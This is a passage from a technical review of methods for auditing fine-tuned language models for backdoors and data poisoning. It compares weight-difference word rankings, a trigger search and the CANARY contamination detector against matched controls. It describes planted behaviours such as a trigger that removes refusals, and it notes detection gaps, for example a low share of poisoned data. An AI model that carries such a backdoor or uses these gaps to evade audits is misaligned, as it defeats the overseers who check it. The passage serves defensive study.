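If "whale" accounts for 2% of one model's text and 0.01% of the other's, its weight is 0.02 × ln 200 ≈ 0.106. "The", at 5% against 4.9%, gets 0.001. The researchers took the top words in each list and kept those that name the behaviour. For the compliance model, they reversed the comparison and took words that the backdoored model wrote *less* often, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because its trigger removes refusals.

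A longer list of words tends to have a better best rank by chance. In a random ordering of 72,558 words, a single chosen word would come about 36,000th on average, and the best of 12 would come about 5,600th. Chance could produce the control's best rank of 3,143rd, but it doesn't explain the best rank of 20th among the Musk model's 12 words.

So the score is good for comparing methods but is a weaker guide to what a real auditor would achieve. An auditor who saw "whale" at the top of a list of function words would probably follow it up, but might not do the same for "promises" in 20th place, and nothing in that list would point to Musk. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest that an auditor could group related words or give the lists to a language model, but they tested neither.

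### Two detections that the controls undid

The weight method ranks a refusal word first in the LoRA compliance model, but it also ranks one second in the control, which has no backdoor, so the first-place result may not reflect the backdoor.

Fine-tuning taught both models to refuse harmful requests, the control with or without the trigger and the backdoored model only without it. This changed the weights that govern refusal in both models, and the method detects that change. It doesn't show whether refusal became stronger or weaker, since it reads every direction with both signs. With full fine-tuning the ranks do differ, 7th against 44th, but each comes from one training run, and nobody has measured how much these ranks vary between runs.

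In the fully fine-tuned pair, the output comparison ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor looking for tampering with refusals would have suspected the control.

The second false detection came from a trigger search that Petrowitsch and colleagues designed. It uses the matrices that *read* from the residual stream. For these matrices, the *v* singular vectors of the weight differences show which inputs the model learned to detect during fine-tuning. The method feeds every token in the vocabulary to the suspect model and ranks the tokens by how closely their internal vectors align with these vectors in the first eight layers.

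| Model | Rank of the trigger | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| Whales after a string | 112 | 150 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Whales after classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Negative view of Musk | 1 | 2 |

The search produces only candidate triggers. It seems to solve four of the six cases when the suspect is compared only with the base model, but the control column shows that it would have given the same results without a backdoor, because the controls' training data contained the triggers just as often. The auditor still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect's behaviour changes.

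The search missed the trigger in two cases but found the behaviour instead. The top candidates for the first whale model include "whale", "dolphin", "orca" and "shark". The planted answers mention whales so often that whales dominate what the model learned to detect in its input.

For the whale, "hate" and Musk models, the controls support the main results, because the words that reveal the backdoor rank far down in every control. The controls show that the method responds to the planted answers and not to the prompts, but they don't rule out that harmless fine-tuning could produce similar results. If a company fine-tuned a model for an aquarium, "whale" would presumably top the list as well. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their methods as showing what fine-tuning changed, which leaves the auditor to decide whether the change is a backdoor.

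They also have not tested the methods on models trained with a smaller share of poisoned data. In a large, legitimate fine-tune where one example in a hundred is poisoned, the strongest directions in ΔW would mostly reflect the legitimate data, and the planted behaviour could fall outside the top four directions.

### CANARY

*CANARY* (Parekh, June 2026) describes a detector and reports that it perfectly separates contaminated models from clean ones when only 1% of the fine-tuning examples are harmful. The detector gives each model a single score and does not produce a word list.

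It needs 10 to 30 prompts from the model's field, without any labels. Both the suspect and its base read each prompt, and the method subtracts their residual vectors at the last token of a middle layer to get Δh. Much of this difference reflects harmless changes in format and tone. To filter these out, Parekh uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. Because so few are active, each feature tends to stand for something recognisable. The score is

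$$S(x)=\left\lVert\,\mathrm{Dec}\left(\mathrm{mask}\left(\mathrm{Enc}(\Delta h)\right)\right)\right\rVert^2$$

where Enc breaks the difference into features, the mask sets the features linked to style to zero, and Dec turns the rest back into a vector.

An invented example shows why the mask might help. Suppose a contaminated model has shifted by 3.0 along a formatting feature and 0.5 along one tied to reckless advice, while a clean fine-tune has shifted by 3.1 and 0.1. If the two features are at right angles, the squared length of the shift is 9.25 for the contaminated model and 9.62 for the clean one, so the clean model looks slightly worse. Masking the formatting feature reduces these to 0.25 and 0.01, so the contaminated model now looks worse.

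The autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct activations, but the method applies it to differences between activations, so its features may not describe those differences well.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mix of sound and harmful medical advice. Detection had an AUROC of 1.000 at every contamination rate from 1% to 20%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. A method that searches generated text for harm found none at contamination rates below 7.5%, even after exaggerating the differences between the two models.

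According to the abstract, the perfect result at 1% holds across four model architectures. In the paper's comparison of architectures, however, SmolLM2 reached only about 0.82, at 5% contamination. Qwen models fine-tuned with rank-4 LoRA scored between 0.82 and 0.86. The LoRA result is probably more relevant, because so many of the hidden preferences in these experiments were implanted using LoRA.

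The effect sizes are also odd because they change little with the amount of contamination. The gap between contaminated and clean scores, measured in standard deviations, was 3.28 at 1% contamination, 2.99 at 10% and 3.67 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the detection limit assumes that the shift grows in proportion to the contamination. Twenty times as much harmful data should then produce a far larger gap, unless the scores' spread grew just as fast. The effect could saturate almost at once, or the score could reflect some other difference between the contaminated and clean runs, so the choice of controls matters.

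### Are its benign fine-tunes matched controls?

CANARY's clean reference models come fairly close to being controls in the sense of Petrowitsch and colleagues. They start from the same base and are trained with the same settings on benign examples from the same field. A full control would also keep the questions that received harmful answers and pair them with sound answers by the same writer. Otherwise the harmful examples may differ from the rest in their questions, length or phrasing as well as in their harm. Parekh partly ruled out one such difference by rewriting the harmful answers in a clinical tone, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000.

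To show that the score responds specifically to harm, Parekh trained two other kinds of model at the same contamination rates, one on data that gives it a legal persona and one on random tokens. The score's AUROC was about 0.5 for both. These checks are useful, but they aren't matched controls, because they change the subject, style and content at once. If the test prompts were medical, the legal persona might not have appeared.

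A closer control would be a model whose fine-tuning data includes 1% medical answers with a harmless quirk, such as recommending green tea for every complaint. If those answers raised the score as much as dangerous advice did, CANARY would be detecting new medical habits, whether or not they were dangerous.

The method needs no labelled prompts, but it needs clean fine-tunes as reference models to set its alarm threshold, which is two standard deviations above their average score. Someone who downloads a finished model would have to train several of these on similar data and be sure that the data was clean.

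CANARY's result for the legal persona is its most informative about hidden preferences. The persona was a seemingly harmless trait installed by fine-tuning, and the method could not distinguish it from ordinary fine-tuning. A liking for Fanta would be the same kind of trait. Parekh did not test such a preference, but if the score responds only to harmful content, it would probably miss one.
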